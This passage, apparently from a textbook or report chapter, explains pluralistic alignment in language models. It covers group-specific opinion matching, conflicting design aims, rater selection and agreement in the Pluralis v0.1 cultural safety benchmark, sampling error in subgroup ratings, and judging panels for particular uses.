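If none of the candidates deserves the last word everywhere, one response is to stop looking for a single verdict. Researchers call the attempt to build disagreement into a model's behaviour pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works on it and distinguish three aims that earlier papers often mixed up. Suppose a user asks whether a daughter should give up her job to care for her father. A model could set out the main positions that people hold. It could argue from a position that the user selects. Or, over many conversations, it could give each answer as often as people do:

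$$P_{\text{model}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\ g)\approx P_{\text{people}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\ g),$$

where $g$ is some group of people. Wu and Bodhwani treat the choice of $g$ as a separate matter from the choice of aim. It might be everyone, one country, or the women of one country, and the results can be very different. Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men say no to the question. A model that gets them the wrong way round, with 20% for women and 80% for men, will still match the national figure of 50% exactly, while being 60 points out for each sex.

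Matching public opinion is also the wrong aim for some tasks. If 30% of the public would mark down a woman who applies for an engineering job, a hiring program still shouldn't do so 30% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it, and list several aims a designer might have: estimating how common each opinion is, giving every perspective equal room, making minority views easier to find, or protecting the group that a system serves worst. These aims can conflict. In the earlier example, where 60% of women and 20% of men object to the daughter stories, a designer who follows the average would keep the stories, while one who protects the worst-served group would change them.

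*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most in using separate standards for each country. The benchmark has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, written by local teams instead of adapted from American ones. Each prompt combines a harmless sentence with a harmless picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. Giving a clock is physically safe, but the Chinese phrase for it sounds almost like the phrase for attending a funeral. Three raters from the country concerned therefore judge a response twice, once for safety and once for whether it is culturally appropriate. Separating the two matters because a response can be safe but inappropriate. On the English prompts from Pakistan, one model scored 0 for safety violations and 0.41 for inappropriate answers, where 0 is the best possible score on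 both. An automated judge produced these scores, and Parrish and colleagues call them preliminary.

Even when each country is judged separately, someone must choose who represents it, as Parrish and colleagues acknowledge. Their raters for Singapore came from Malay and Tamil groups, with none from the Chinese majority. All eight raters of Hindi and Tamil responses for India were Hindus. Agreement between raters was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, which nine of the researchers rated themselves. The two Korean groups differed in membership as well as language, so it is unclear whether language explains the gap.

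Parrish and colleagues conclude that a single label can't represent the range of opinion within a country. They specifically mention that gender norms vary with a rater's other identities. Norms also change, so the labels will need regular updates. Some prompts may have no right answer without knowing who is asking. Their automated judge, built because human rating is too slow, missed about two-thirds of the violations that people had found in the models with few violations.

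Separate standards for each country raise a further problem for people with ties to more than one. A Nigerian woman living in Toronto who writes to a chatbot in English could fall under a Nigerian, a Canadian or an American standard. The developer has to pick one, guess from her language and location, or ask her.

**Publishing the spread of ratings.** Instead of announcing that a story is or isn't acceptable, researchers can report how many people in each group thought so. Lee and colleagues recommend doing this for model judges, with a separate figure for agreement with each group of raters. It hides less than a majority vote and lets readers apply their own threshold. It also needs many more people. A survey of 1,000 adults sounds large, but dividing it by sex, four age bands and five regions leaves an average of 25 in each cell, and a typical error of

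$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{25}}=10\ \text{percentage points}.$$

Differences of that size between, say, young women in the north and in the south would often be noise, and a model trained to reproduce them would learn a stereotype about northerners.

The researchers also decide how to divide up the opinions. Suppose respondents either accept the daughter stories or object to them. A rule that gives every view equal room then gives each side half. If the researchers split the objectors into those who want more sons and those who want paid carers, objectors get two-thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. Respondents can also choose only among the answers on the form, so if none mentions paid carers, the spread of opinions will show no support for them. Even with a perfect spread, the model still has to make the carer in its next story a son, a daughter or somebody else.

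Each use of a language model could have its own panel of judges. For a program that sorts job applications in Ohio, employment lawyers and people who have applied for such jobs seem the right judges, and local opinion about who makes a good engineer hardly matters. For a chatbot that writes bedtime stories in Hindi, a company might ask Indian parents and teachers, and young women who have recently left home. A search tool that reports employment figures mostly needs a statistician. This lets each group judge what it is good at judging, and it makes disagreements easier to discuss because people can focus on a particular harm to particular readers.

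The company that picks the panel still has a good deal of influence over the answer, and it also decides what counts as one use. A single use is easy to define for a hiring program but harder for a general chatbot. In one conversation, a user may ask a chatbot for the share of Indian carers who are women, a story about one of them, and advice on whether to become a carer. The panel that approved the story has no particular standing to judge the advice, and the user won't notice when one panel's standard replaces another's.
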